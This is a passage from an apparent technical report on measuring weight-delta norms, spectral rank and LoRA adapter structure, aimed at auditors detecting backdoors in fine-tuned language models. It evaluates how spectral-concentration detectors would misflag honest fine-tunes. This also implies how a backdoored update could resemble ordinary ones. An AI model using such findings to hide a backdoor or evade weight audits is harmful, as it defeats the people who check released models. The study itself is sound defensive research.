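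An auditor can still use the estimate when the model card gives the learning rate and the number of steps. If the per-entry norm is ten times larger than the estimate, either the gradients were unusually consistent or the card omits part of the training. A backdoor is only one of many possible explanations.

### Learning rate, steps and data

Both limits are proportional to the learning rate, and in controlled experiments the distance moved is approximately proportional to it too. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) describes fine-tuning versions of a 30-million-weight OLMo model, with different amounts of pretraining, at a range of learning rates. The distance moved was approximately proportional to the learning rate and did not depend on the amount of pretraining. Khilar trained a block of early layers in GPT-2-medium on clean data for eight epochs (passes through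 the data). The block's delta reached 0.86 times the size found in an ordinary clean fine-tune. At a quarter of the learning rate it reached 0.25 times that size, where a proportional rule would have predicted about 0.22. These models are small, but nothing in Adam's formula suggests that the rule would fail in larger ones.

The norm grows more slowly than the number of training steps. In Altaf's code experiments, it grew at close to the square root of the step count. On Qwen, 2.7 times as many steps gave 1.60 times the norm, where a square root would give 1.64. On SmolLM2, 2.5 times as many steps gave 1.66 times the norm, compared with 1.58 for a square root. Growth was somewhat slower than a square root in Khilar's GPT-2 experiment, where one, two, four and eight epochs gave 0.49, 0.48, 0.67 and 0.86 times the ordinary size. The first doubling made almost no difference.

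The effect of more data is harder to isolate, because a larger dataset usually means more updates. *On the Importance of Data Size in Probing Fine-tuned Models* (2022) separated the two by giving models trained on the full dataset, on 7,000 examples and on 2,500 examples the same number of updates. Most of the difference between the models then disappeared. The study tested what linguistic knowledge the layers retained, not how far the weights moved, but it suggests that the number of updates matters more than the variety of examples.

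People also change the learning rate when they have more data, but the advice on how to do so conflicts. In *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025), the best learning rate for Llama-3.1-8B fell from 2e-4 on 5,000 mathematics problems to 2e-5 on 100,000. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), a large sweep over Qwen and Llama models, found the opposite: for full fine-tuning, the best rate rose by a factor of about 2.6 for every tenfold increase in training tokens. The studies differ in several ways, including that the first trained LoRA adapters, for which the second found a smaller rise of about 1.5 times. Neither study measured norms. Under the random-walk rule, assuming the same batch size, twenty times the data would give a delta less than half as large if the learning rate followed the first result, while ten times the data would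 give one about eight times as large if it followed the second. Dataset size, which model cards often mention, is therefore a poor predictor of delta size unless the learning rate is also known.

The type of text has a smaller effect. Altaf trained on Wikipedia articles and on the same articles with their words in random order, using nearly the same number of steps. On Qwen, the norms were 12.1 for the normal text and 12.3 for the scrambled text. On SmolLM2, they were 17.4 and 20.8, so the scrambled text moved the weights 20% further, even though a model can learn little from it beyond word frequencies.

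### Weight decay, frozen layers and long runs

Weight decay shrinks every weight towards zero. In AdamW, the usual variant of Adam, each step shrinks each weight by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the decay setting. With a learning rate of 2e-5, a decay setting of 0.01 and 1,000 steps, the total shrinkage is 0.02%. With a decay setting of 0.1 it is 0.2%, more than the entire change in Khilar's clean models. Altaf and Khilar both turned weight decay off, so their norms don't include this effect.

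Over a long run, weight decay can change the weights as much as learning does. With a learning rate of 1e-4 and a decay setting of 0.1, 100,000 steps of decay alone would shrink the weights to about 37% of their original size, a relative norm of 63%. The real effect would be smaller because gradients push useful weights back up. Decay alone shrinks all the weights in the same proportion, so their cosine with the base stays at exactly 1. An auditor who sees a large relative norm and a cosine very close to 1 should suspect decay or some other rescaling.

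The norm of the weight change grows with the square root of the number of moving weights, so training only a quarter of a model's weights halves the norm if each moves as far as it would have in full training. Frozen matrices have a delta of exactly zero, so it is better to report norms for each matrix as well as for the whole model. LoRA adapters need separate treatment because a scaling factor also affects the size of their weight change.

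The code and mathematics specialists probably moved by about 90% or more because they went through long runs of continued pretraining, often at higher learning rates. At a fixed learning rate, a random walk would need about 130 times as many steps to reach a relative norm of 90% as to reach 8%. That is a lot of training compared with ordinary instruction tuning, but not compared with pretraining.

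### Size does not measure effect

A large delta can be harmless, and a small one can change a model's behaviour substantially. The clearest test is to add a random change to the base model that is the same size as a real one. Altaf did this with Qwen3-0.6B, whose post-training moved the weights by 12.7%, by drawing random numbers for each attention and processing matrix and scaling them to the norm of that matrix's real delta. Altaf then tested the result on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 arithmetic word problems.

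| Qwen3-0.6B (Altaf) | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base model | 59.5% |
| Base plus random change, first draw | 4.1% |
| Base plus random change, second draw | 4.8% |
| Base plus change with the real delta's singular values but random directions | 5.8% |
| Instruct model (base plus the real change) | 64.5% |
| Instruct model plus random change | 11.9% |

The real change produced a working assistant, while random changes of the same size destroyed the model's ability to do arithmetic. The base and instruct models were tested with different prompt formats, so the small gain from 59.5% to 64.5% is less certain than the collapse after random changes. In the base model's format, the instruct model scored only 19.9%, but 59% of its answers hit the length limit. Of the answers that finished, 42% were right, compared with 7% to 8% after a random change. The experiment covers one small model and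 one task, but the gap between real and random changes is far too wide for sampling error to explain.

The size of a delta can also change a good deal with little effect on some scores. Khan and colleagues multiplied one fine-tune's delta, whose norm was only 0.44% of the base norm, by different factors before adding it back to the base. Accuracy on their general test was 79.1% with a tenth of the delta, 91.9% with 70% and 91.8% with 150%, so more than doubling the norm barely changed this score. But accuracy on texts padded with filler words fell from 71.4% to 60.7% between 70% and 150% of the delta.

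Training that fails to teach a preference can move the weights as far as training that succeeds. Altaf ran DPO on 10,000 pairs of answers, then repeated the run after swapping the preferred and rejected answers in a random half of the pairs, which left no overall preference to learn. The first model picked the preferred answer in 65% of held-out pairs, and the second did so in 51%, about chance. The weight changes had a norm of 1.37 in both runs.

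Comparing models' outputs directly is closer to what a user cares about. Kishino and colleagues used the probabilities that each model assigned to the same 10,000 texts to estimate the KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two models' predictions are. The median was 0.40 bits per byte of text for the 66 pairs of fine-tune and base from the hub, compared with 0.95 for random pairs of models of the same type and 2.2 for random pairs of any type.

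This scale also has odd features. Converting a model to 8 bits, which is not meant to change its behaviour, gave a median of 0.44, slightly more than fine-tuning did. Models trained from different random seeds differed by only about 0.1, though their weights presumably have little in common entry by entry. Weights can also keep drifting while the model's predictions hardly change. In the late pretraining runs where squared weight distance grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps, output divergence grew with a power of only 0.15 to 0.33.

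Output divergence also depends on the text used to measure it. In Altaf's experiment, perplexity on Wikipedia text, which is higher when a model predicts text worse, rose from 18.1 to 33.1 after a random change and to 50.1 after the real post-training change. By that measure, the working instruct model was more damaged than the model broken by the random change, because post-training had taught it to write like an assistant rather than an encyclopedia.

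## Measuring rank: how many directions a full fine-tune uses

A delta's norm doesn't show how many directions the change uses. Some backdoor detectors are based on the assumption that a hidden rule needs unusually few directions, so an auditor needs a way to count them.

Strictly, the rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values. Full fine-tuning changes practically every direction at least slightly, so nearly every delta has the maximum rank, the smaller of the matrix's two dimensions. Researchers therefore instead use measures that ignore or discount weak directions. Altaf compared five such measures on the same updates and got very different results.

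### Five measures on one spectrum

A matrix's spectrum is the list of its singular values from largest to smallest. Here is a made-up spectrum for a 100 by 100 delta, with a few large values followed by many small ones. The energy of a direction is the square of its singular value, and the energies add up to the squared Frobenius norm.

| Directions | Singular value of each | Energy of each | Energy of the group |
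|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 400 | 400 |
| 9 | 6 | 36 | 324 |
| 20 | 4 | 16 | 320 |
| 30 | 2 | 4 | 120 |
| 37 | 1 | 1 | 37 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The total energy is about 1,201. One direction holds a third of it, and the 70 weakest directions together hold 13%.

- The threshold count is the number of singular values that are at least 1% of the largest. The cut-off here is 0.2, and 97 values pass it.
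- The entropy effective rank divides each singular value by the sum of all of them (251.3) to get its share *q*, computes the entropy −Σ *q* ln *q*, and raises *e* to that power. If *k* directions were equally strong and the rest were zero, the answer would be exactly *k*. Here the entropy is 4.30 and the answer is 74.
- The 90% energy rank is the smallest number of directions, starting from the strongest, that hold 90% of the energy. That is 1,081 here. The strongest 30 directions hold 1,044, and it takes ten more to pass the mark, so the answer is 40.
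- The participation ratio uses each direction's share of the energy, *p*, and equals 1 / Σ *p*². Here it is 8.1.
- The stable rank is the total energy divided by the energy of the strongest direction, 1,201 / 400, which is 3.0.

So the same matrix uses 97 directions, or 3, or something in between. The measures disagree because they give different weight to the strongest directions. A single formula covers most of the range:

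R = (Σ *p*^α)^(1/(1−α))

A larger α gives strong directions more weight. At α = 0 the formula counts every nonzero direction, at α = 2 it gives the participation ratio, and as α grows without limit it approaches the stable rank. R never increases with α for any matrix, so the drop from 97 to 3 is not evidence that the delta is special. Showing that it is special requires comparing these values with those of a matrix with no structure.

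### The noise baseline

The natural comparison is a matrix of the same shape filled with independent random numbers. Its stable rank follows from two facts. If the entries have variance 1, the total energy of an *m* by *n* matrix is about *mn*, one unit per entry. Random matrix theory puts the largest singular value of a big matrix close to √*m* + √*n*. Dividing the total energy by the square of that value gives

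stable rank of noise ≈ *mn* / (√*m* + √*n*)²

A random square matrix has a stable rank of about a quarter of its maximum rank, so about 25 for a 100 by 100 matrix. Random matrix theory also gives approximate values for the other measures.

| Measure | Made-up delta | Random 100 by 100 matrix | Delta is below noise by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold count | 97 | 99 | 2% |
| Entropy effective rank | 74 | 81 | 9% |
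| 90% energy rank | 40 | 51 | 22% |
| Participation ratio | 8.1 | 50 | 84% |
| Stable rank | 3.0 | 25 | 88% |

The delta's threshold count of 97 out of 100 is close to that of noise, but its stable rank shows that it is far from random.

The baseline depends on the shape of the matrix. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the query and output attention matrices are square, while the key and value matrices are 128 by 896. The formula gives a stable rank of 25% of the maximum for the square matrices and 53% for the others. Altaf checked it by subtracting two copies of the model initialized with different random numbers, and the stable ranks matched the formula to within one percentage point for every shape. A stable rank of 25% of the maximum is therefore ordinary noise in a query matrix, but less than half of what noise would give in a value matrix. After Altaf's instruction tuning, the value matrices averaged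 25.1% and the query matrices 3.2%, so it would make little sense for an auditor to apply a single limit to both.

Falling below noise is easy, though, and even the mismatched OLMo pair did. Altaf therefore also compares each update with the base model's own weights and with fine-tunes on other kinds of text.

### Nineteen matched fine-tunes

Altaf fully fine-tuned two small base models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M, on four kinds of text:

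- 10,000 instructions with answers, from a cleaned version of the Alpaca dataset, where only the answers counted towards the training error
- Wikipedia articles
- Python files
- the same Wikipedia articles with the words of each one in random order

Within each model, every run used the same optimiser settings and about the same number of tokens, three passes over roughly 1.75 million for Qwen and 1.9 million for SmolLM2. Python files are long and fit more tokens into each step, so the code runs took about 700 steps, compared with 1,840 for the instruction runs. Altaf added a code run on each model with about as many steps as the instruction run, which required 2.5 to 2.7 times as many code tokens. Altaf also repeated the instruction, Wikipedia and code runs once each with a new random seed and a new sample of data.

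The DPO runs, including the control with half its preference labels swapped, started from the instruction-tuned Qwen model. The figures below are averages over all the attention and processing matrices (168 in Qwen). All of them except the energy shares are fractions of the maximum rank.

| Matrix (Altaf) | Threshold count | 90% energy rank | Stable rank | Energy in the strongest direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
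| Qwen2.5-0.5B, instructions | 0.973 | 0.541 | 0.097 | 4.2% |
| Wikipedia | 0.972 | 0.531 | 0.093 | 4.0% |
| Python code | 0.975 | 0.543 | 0.094 | 3.8% |
| Shuffled words | 0.941 | 0.440 | 0.042 | 9.0% |
| DPO | 0.966 | 0.536 | 0.053 | 5.8% |
| DPO, half the labels swapped | 0.967 | 0.537 | 0.055 | 5.7% |
| Base model's own weights | 0.976 | 0.590 | 0.178 | 2.2% |
| Noise | 0.996 | 0.716 | 0.436 | 0.6% |
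| SmolLM2-360M, instructions | 0.951 | 0.439 | 0.025 | 8.3% |
| Wikipedia | 0.948 | 0.425 | 0.020 | 9.6% |
| Python code | 0.963 | 0.432 | 0.034 | 5.5% |
| Shuffled words | 0.863 | 0.275 | 0.009 | 21.0% |
| Base model's own weights | 0.982 | 0.562 | 0.140 | 1.6% |
| Noise | 0.996 | 0.659 | 0.354 | 0.5% |

The Qwen instruction update reaches 97% of full rank by the threshold count, almost the same as noise, but its stable rank is 4.5 times lower than that of noise. Altaf began the project thinking that fine-tuning looked almost like noise, because the threshold count was the first measure tried.

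The 1% cut-off is also arbitrary. If the cut-off is 10% of the largest singular value, the Qwen instruction update falls to 79% of full rank, while noise falls only to 96%. The SmolLM2 instruction update falls from 95% to 46%. With the strongest direction removed from each matrix, the Qwen update still has a lower stable rank than noise (0.126 against 0.440), so a single outlier direction doesn't explain the low stable ranks.

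### What changes the concentration

The choice of base model had a larger effect than the choice of ordinary text. With the same instruction data and settings, the stable rank was 0.097 on Qwen and 0.025 on SmolLM2. Their noise baselines differ only slightly, so the stable rank is 4.5 times below the baseline on Qwen and about 14 times below it on SmolLM2.

Fine-tuning Qwen on instructions, Wikipedia or code produced nearly the same stable rank, with differences below 0.005 and within the uncertainty. On SmolLM2, stable rank did depend on the data. Code produced the least concentrated change (0.034), Wikipedia the most concentrated (0.020), and instructions fell in between. Repeating a SmolLM2 run with a new seed moved its stable rank by at most 0.0003, so the seed doesn't explain these gaps, though they are small compared with the gap between the two base models. Two runs with similar stable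 ranks may still have changed the weights in different directions.

More training spread the code updates across more directions. The longer code runs reached 0.114 on Qwen, up from 0.094, and 0.042 on SmolLM2, up from 0.034. Altaf cannot match both tokens and steps, but code differed from instructions on SmolLM2 whichever was matched, so step counts don't explain the difference.

Learning a preference had hardly any effect on the spectrum. The DPO update had a stable rank of 0.053, and the control with swapped labels had 0.055. Both are a little over half the value for the preceding instruction tuning. However, Altaf measured the DPO deltas from the instruction-tuned model, not the base, so an auditor who subtracts the base from a finished DPO model would see the sum of both stages' updates.

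Training on shuffled words gave the most concentrated updates. On SmolLM2, 21% of the energy lay in a single direction and the stable rank was 39 times lower than that of noise. This is surprising because shuffled text offers little to learn from, and the training error stayed high (5.4, against 2.2 for ordinary Wikipedia text on Qwen). Altaf tested whether the update mostly pushed the output towards common words. It did to some extent in the later layers, but so did the instruction and code updates, and the cause remains unknown. People are unlikely to publish models trained on scrambled articles, but the result shows that data with no trigger or hidden behaviour can produce an update as concentrated as anyone could expect from a backdoor.

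These are small models, and two seeds per recipe give only a rough idea of run-to-run variation. Only Qwen had DPO runs.

### Thirteen released pairs

Altaf also measured official releases with up to eight billion weights, comparing each real matrix with one random matrix of the same shape.

| Released update (Altaf) | Threshold count | Stable rank | Stable rank of noise | Times below noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
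| Qwen2.5-0.5B instruct | 0.990 | 0.280 | 0.434 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.990 | 0.200 | 0.432 | 2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B | 0.981 | 0.194 | 0.434 | 2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 0.987 | 0.191 | 0.432 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.989 | 0.124 | 0.342 | 2.8 |
| SmolLM2-135M instruct | 0.971 | 0.086 | 0.354 | 4.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.980 | 0.082 | 0.373 | 4.5 |
| OLMo 2 1B, base to SFT | 0.939 | 0.080 | 0.336 | 4.2 |
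| SmolLM2-1.7B instruct | 0.959 | 0.075 | 0.336 | 4.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B instruct | 0.969 | 0.051 | 0.432 | 8.5 |
| SmolLM2-360M instruct | 0.964 | 0.039 | 0.356 | 9.1 |
| OLMo 2 1B, DPO to reinforcement learning | 0.922 | 0.013 | 0.336 | 26 |
| OLMo 2 1B, SFT to DPO | 0.908 | 0.012 | 0.336 | 27 |

The threshold count lies between 91% and 99% for every pair, while the stable rank varies by a factor of more than twenty. The two lowest stable ranks are hard to interpret because those OLMo updates are so small that rounding accounts for most of their directions. Without them, the stable rank still varies sevenfold, from 0.039 to 0.280.

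A typical honest delta has dozens or hundreds of strong directions. Depending on the model, each matrix has an average of 22 to 243 directions stronger than the largest that a random update of the same size would produce.

The size of a weight change is a poor guide to how concentrated it is in a few directions. Qwen2.5-Math's change has a larger norm than its base weights, yet it is much less concentrated than the change in Qwen2.5-1.5B instruct, which moved by about 1%. At 0.5B the order is reversed, and the specialist model, Coder, has a more concentrated change than the instruct release.

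For someone building a detector, the most useful comparison is between fine-tunes of the same base model. Altaf's instruction tune of Qwen2.5-0.5B had a stable rank of 0.097, compared with 0.280 for the official instruct release. Both tunes are honest, but their stable ranks differ almost threefold. Altaf could not explain the difference, and the official release's training data and recipe are not public.

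### Why "high rank" and "concentrated" are both true

Earlier papers described this kind of update in opposite terms. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) continued the pretraining of Llama-2-7B on up to 20 billion tokens of Python code and measured the 90% energy rank of the delta. After only 0.25 billion tokens, it was already 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical LoRA adapter, and it rose with more training. They concluded that full fine-tuning finds high-rank changes. They did not find the spectrum unusual, because adding a little random noise to a weight matrix produced a similar spectrum.

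That noise test compared the full weight matrices, in which the base weights dominate, and didn't compare the delta itself with noise. The 90% energy rank also does little to distinguish the delta from noise. Biderman and colleagues needed about 2,000 of 4,096 directions to hold 90% of the energy in one query matrix of the base model, and the delta had a similar spectrum. A random matrix of the same size needs about 2,090, so by that measure the delta could look like noise however strong its leading directions were. Biderman and colleagues acknowledged that they had analysed only continued pretraining and that instruction tuning might give a lower rank. On Altaf's small models, the instruction updates needed 54% and 44% of the directions, close to the values for Wikipedia and code.

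Mukherjee and colleagues reported that updates from DPO and three other preference or reinforcement-learning methods reached 99.2% to 99.8% of the maximum rank. They too counted directions, using a tolerance they don't state. Their updates were also sparse, but a few hundred scattered changes in each row are normally enough to give a matrix full rank. Rounding in the stored weights also adds many faint directions.

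Ryu, Seo and Yoo (2023), in *Efficient Storage of Fine-Tuned Models via Low-Rank Approximation of Weight Residuals*, described deltas as strongly low-rank. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large, an older text-classification model, and found that the deltas' singular values fell much faster than expected for a random matrix, and faster than those of the base model. They kept only the strongest directions in each delta matrix and tested the model on eight language tasks.

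| Directions kept per matrix (Ryu and colleagues) | Average score |
|---|---|
| 8 | 86.2 |
| 32 | 88.2 |
| 128 | 89.0 |
| 256 | 89.1 |
| All | 89.4 |

Eight directions preserve most of the performance, but adding more closes the remaining gap slowly. With eight directions, the gap was widest, at more than six points, on the two tasks that had trained about 37 times as long as the others. This agrees with the growth in rank that Biderman and colleagues saw over a long run.

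A spectrum with a few large singular values and a long tail of small ones explains all of these findings. Eight directions recover so much, and the stable rank is low, because the few large values dominate. The tail still contains many directions and a meaningful share of the energy, so counting directions or requiring 90% of the energy gives a large number.

The tail also contributes to performance. Altaf deleted directions from the post-training update of Qwen3-0.6B and sampled the model's answers to 300 arithmetic problems. Removing the weakest 17% of directions, which hold 1.1% of the energy, made no measurable difference. Keeping only about the strongest eighth, which hold 41% of the energy, reduced accuracy from 63.4% to 59.3%.

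### What this means for a detector

Several detectors treat concentration as suspicious. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues expect a backdoored adapter to have "concentrated singular values with high energy and low entropy". Their entropy feature is the logarithm of the entropy effective rank defined above. *Z-PEFT* (2026), another adapter detector, uses the largest singular value's share of the sum as one of its features. A forensic check in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) flags matrices whose difference from a trusted reference is concentrated, though the paper warns that harmless adaptation can also concentrate the difference.

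Suppose a detector builder used Altaf's instruction, Wikipedia and code runs on Qwen2.5-0.5B as a reference population. Their stable ranks lie between 0.092 and 0.114, so the builder might flag any update below 0.09. That limit would flag the honest DPO update (0.053) and eight of the thirteen released pairs. Dividing each stable rank by its noise baseline and applying the equivalent limit reduces the eight to four, which are Qwen2.5-1.5B instruct, SmolLM2-360M instruct and the two small OLMo stages. The baseline therefore removes some false alarms that come only from the shapes of the matrices, but not those that come from the base model or the recipe. With or without the correction, the limit would also have flagged all the SmolLM2 fine-tunes.

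None of these models had a backdoor, as far as anyone knows, so we can't tell from these figures how concentrated a backdoored full fine-tune would be. It could be more concentrated than any of them, but there is little room for that on a model like SmolLM2-360M, where an ordinary Wikipedia run already puts nearly 10% of the energy in one direction.

Some detectors examine the spectrum of the suspect model's weights without subtracting a base. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on trojan detection, describes one such method, in which anomalies in the spectrum may indicate a backdoor. For a fine-tuned language model, this loses most of the signal, because no singular value of the full matrix can shift by more than the largest singular value of the delta, and the delta is usually small. Altaf found that post-training changed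 the entropy effective rank of Qwen3-0.6B's weights by 0.13%, while a random change of the same size, which ruined the model's arithmetic, changed it by 0.50%. Entropy effective rank cannot distinguish a working update from a destructive one, though other summaries of the full spectrum might be more sensitive.

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested each of their features alone, averaging over the four attention matrices. The two concentration features reached an AUC of 0.75 to 0.83, where AUC is the chance that a random backdoored adapter scores above a random clean one and 0.5 is guessing. They had to let either high or low values of each feature indicate a backdoor, because which one does can change from one base model to another. A rule that always treats higher concentration as more suspicious can therefore be backwards for some models.

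## Measuring adapters: what LoRA deltas look like

Wei and colleagues counted more adapters than full fine-tunes on the hub, and some detectors examine only adapters. An auditor doesn't need to subtract base weights to get the delta, because an adapter already stores it as two thin matrices and a scale factor. However, some measures that suit full fine-tunes need a different baseline for adapters.

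### From two thin matrices to a delta

For each matrix that the trainer chooses to adapt, the delta is

ΔW = (α / r) · B · A

If the base matrix has *m* rows and *n* columns, B has *m* rows and *r* columns, and A has *r* rows and *n* columns, where *r* is the rank. A picks out *r* patterns in the input, and B writes *r* patterns to the output. The trainer sets the constant α in advance, and α/r scales the adapter's effect. Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so the delta is zero at first and the model behaves like its base.

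Some trainers use rank-stabilised LoRA, which scales the product BA by α/√r instead of α/r. An auditor therefore needs *r*, α and the choice of formula to calculate the delta, and these normally come from the adapter's settings. Two adapters with the same BA can have deltas of different sizes if their settings differ.

| Settings | α/r | Norm of the delta | α/√r | Norm of the delta, rank-stabilised |
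|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 16, α = 32 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 24 |
| r = 64, α = 16 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 2 | 6 |

Under the usual formula, the first delta is eight times as large as the second, but multiplying only B and A would give the same norm for both. Using the wrong formula causes a fourfold error at rank 16 and an eightfold error at rank 64.

The scaling factor can also affect how the model behaves. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, multiplied trained adapters by different strengths before adding them to their base models, which has the same effect as changing α. With a rank-256 adapter for Mistral-7B, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 9.7 at the trained strength to 9,092 at twice that strength. With a rank-16 adapter for Qwen2.5-7B, the same doubling raised it only from 6.7 to 6.8.

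Leaving out the scaling factor is harmless if a later step cancels it. Ye, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis on distribution and clustering of weight*, multiplied B by A without it, but then normalised the results across the seven types of matrix in each model. That normalisation cancels any factor shared by all the matrices, whereas a norm computed directly from the unscaled product would still be off by that factor.

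The random-walk estimate for full fine-tuning doesn't apply to adapters either. Adam updates the entries of A and B, and α/r then scales their product, so two adapters trained with the same learning rate for the same number of steps can change the weights by very different amounts.

Trainers also choose which matrices to adapt. In *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, Prasanth K (2026) adapted all four attention matrices of Google's Gemma 2 9B. The image-generator adapters in *Adapters as Data* (Grävinghoff, Wehmeyer and colleagues, 2026) change only the query and value matrices. If each adapted matrix changes by the same amount, adapting twice as many raises the norm of the whole-model delta by 41%. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' detector reads all four attention matrices in a layer, so an adapter that changes only queries and values also leaves it without a delta for two of them.

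### Singular values without the large matrix

A rank-16 delta has at most 16 nonzero singular values, however large the matrix. An auditor can compute them from a 16 by 16 matrix using the QR decomposition, which splits a thin matrix into a matrix Q, whose columns have length one and are at right angles to one another, and a small square matrix R.

```
B   = Q_B · R_B            (m × r) · (r × r)
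Aᵀ  = Q_A · R_A            (n × r) · (r × r)
ΔW  = (α/r) · Q_B · (R_B · R_Aᵀ) · Q_Aᵀ
```

Multiplying by Q_B or Q_Aᵀ changes the singular vectors but not the singular values, so the singular values of ΔW are those of the small core, R_B · R_Aᵀ, multiplied by α/r. The Frobenius norm alone can be computed more directly by multiplying the *r* by *r* matrices BᵀB and AAᵀ entry by entry, adding up the results, taking the square root and multiplying by α/r.

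The noise baseline from the previous section is wrong for adapters. A random 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has a stable rank of about 1,024, while a rank-16 delta's stable rank can't exceed 16, so every adapter would look far more concentrated than noise. The fair baseline is the product of two random thin matrices with the same rank *r* as the adapter. When the matrix dimensions are much larger than *r*, this product's *r* directions have nearly equal strength, so its participation ratio is close to *r*.

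### How much of its rank an adapter uses

Real adapters fall far below that baseline. Moutselos and Maglogiannis (2026), in *The Effect of Tissue Detection on False Positives of Diffusion-Based Artifact Detection*, trained adapters for an image model that learns what normal tissue looks like on microscope slides and flags anything unusual. Each adapter had rank 16 and α = 16, was trained for 1,000 steps, and changed 224 matrices. Across 24 such adapters, the median number of directions needed to capture 90% of a matrix's energy was two. The mean participation ratio was between 2.01 and 2.15, compared with nearly 16 for a random product.

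These adapters all came from one recipe for one image model. Ahnouch and Elaachak (2026), in *Spectral Rank Certification for Foundation Model Adapters*, studied a broader set of 26 public adapters for text and speech models, which together change 684 matrices. For each matrix, they rebuilt the delta and computed its singular values. They then shuffled the channels of the thin factors 999 times, recomputing the singular values each time, to see what the same numbers would produce without their trained arrangement. They counted the directions whose singular values were larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, after correcting for testing many directions at once, and called this count the calibrated effective rank.

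| Public adapters (Ahnouch and Elaachak) | Nominal rank | Median calibrated rank per matrix |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, paraphrase detection | 1 | 0 |
| RoBERTa-large, paraphrase detection | 8 | 1 |
| RoBERTa-large, paraphrase detection | 16 | 1 |
| RoBERTa-large, paraphrase detection | 64 | 2.5 |
| FLAN-T5-large, ten different language tasks | 16 | 1 in every case |
| Whisper-large-v3-turbo, speech recognition | 16 | 1 |
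| LLaMA-7B, instruction tuning | 16 | 3 |
| RoBERTa-base, comma placement | 16 | 4 |

Across all the adapters, a median of one direction per matrix passed the test, and keeping 95% of the energy took a median of three. Raising the paraphrase adapter's nominal rank from 8 to 64 added only one or two passing directions.

The rank-1 adapter would score 0 on this test whatever it had learned. A rank-1 delta has only one nonzero singular value, which is the length of B's only column times the length of A's only row, times the scale. Shuffling a vector's entries doesn't change its length, so the trained value can't exceed the shuffled ones. At higher ranks the test seems to respond mainly to components that line up with one another, so it may miss useful directions that don't.

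Ahnouch and Elaachak made one small check on behaviour, using a RoBERTa adapter for judging whether one sentence follows from another. The full adapter got 18 of 24 examples right, as did a version that kept only the directions that passed the test, about 13% of the rank. A version that kept 95% of the energy got 16 right. Twenty-four examples are too few to rank the three versions.

In their tests on pure noise, counting directions above a random baseline gave false positives. With a baseline of independent random numbers, the procedure wrongly kept at least one direction in 9.4% of matrices made of the same kind of noise. When the noise had rows of unequal size, it did so in 98.2% of matrices and kept 3.6 directions on average. They used shuffling for the public adapters because trained weights are rarely as uniform as ideal noise.

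Prasanth K trained four adapters for Gemma 2 9B with ranks 4, 8, 16 and 32, setting α to twice the rank so that the scale factor stayed at 2. Each adapter trained on the same 10,000 instructions for three passes. The training error fell steadily as the rank increased, from 1.13 to 0.99. The experiment measured how far each adapter shifted the model's internal activations, but not the norm or rank of the weight delta.

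| Mean shift in activations (Prasanth K) | r = 4 | r = 8 | r = 16 | r = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 5 | 18.1 | 20.1 | 19.3 | 22.3 |
| Layer 22 | 80.7 | 84.4 | 86.8 | 93.5 |
| Layer 38 | 321 | 345 | 321 | 331 |

Using eight times as many trainable parameters increased the shift by 23% in layer 5 and 3% in layer 38. This fits the idea that the data and the learning rate determine most of an adapter's effect, while the nominal rank only sets an upper limit. The evidence is weak, though, because Prasanth K used one seed and describes the adapters as undertrained, with outputs on test prompts identical to the base model's.

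A further hint comes from image models. *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging* (2025) describes applying dropout, which randomly switches off parts of an adapter, to community uploads trained with very different settings. The adapters' subjects stayed recognisable even at 90% dropout, although image quality fell noticeably.

Most of the public adapters in the audit perform narrow classification tasks, and the one general instruction adapter kept more directions than most, so these measurements are not a survey of language-model adapters in general. Still, honest adapters with two or three dominant directions are evidently common. If a clean adapter already has a participation ratio of two, a backdoor can't make it much more concentrated, since the minimum is one.

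### What the random seed changes

Two adapters trained on the same data with the same settings but different random seeds can have nearly orthogonal deltas. In *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding*, Ying, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained rank-16 adapters that help a large multimodal model predict brain scans of people watching films. Across 15 seeds, the cosine between two adapters' deltas was 0.026, and the distance between them was 1.396 times their norm, compared with 1.414 for exactly orthogonal deltas. Yet the correlation between the adapters' predictions was 0.934.

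The two deltas end up nearly orthogonal, whatever the data, because A starts with different random values in each run. Every row of BA is a linear combination of A's rows, so the adapter can respond to an input only along those *r* directions. B starts at zero, so A's first gradient is also zero, and in these runs A barely moved afterwards. Two random sets of 16 directions in a 4,096-dimensional space overlap by only about 0.4%. The deltas can still act alike because the model's real inputs probably vary mostly along a limited number of directions, and B can learn to produce similar outputs for those inputs from either starting point.

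The separation isn't always complete. Moutselos and Maglogiannis found distances of 1.08 to 1.10 between seeds and called the updates nearly orthogonal. But for deltas of equal norm, a distance of 1.09 corresponds to a cosine of about 0.4, so training had apparently moved the adapters partly towards common directions. They also recorded how much clean tissue each model wrongly flagged, and the results show that distance tracks behaviour poorly.

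| Difference between two adapters (Moutselos and Maglogiannis) | Distance between deltas | Clean tissue wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Training seed only | 1.08 to 1.10 | 1.6% and 1.2% |
| Same seed, images with marker ink removed from the training data | 0.26 | 10.2% and 10.3% |
| Same seed, new method of choosing training images | 0.32 | 10.3% and 1.6% |
| Same seed, another method of choosing training images | 0.22 | 1.6% and 0.9% |

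Changing the seed moved the weights about three times as far as the data change that removed most of the errors. Even with the seed fixed, removing the ink moved the adapter almost as far as the new selection method did, but did not change the error rate.

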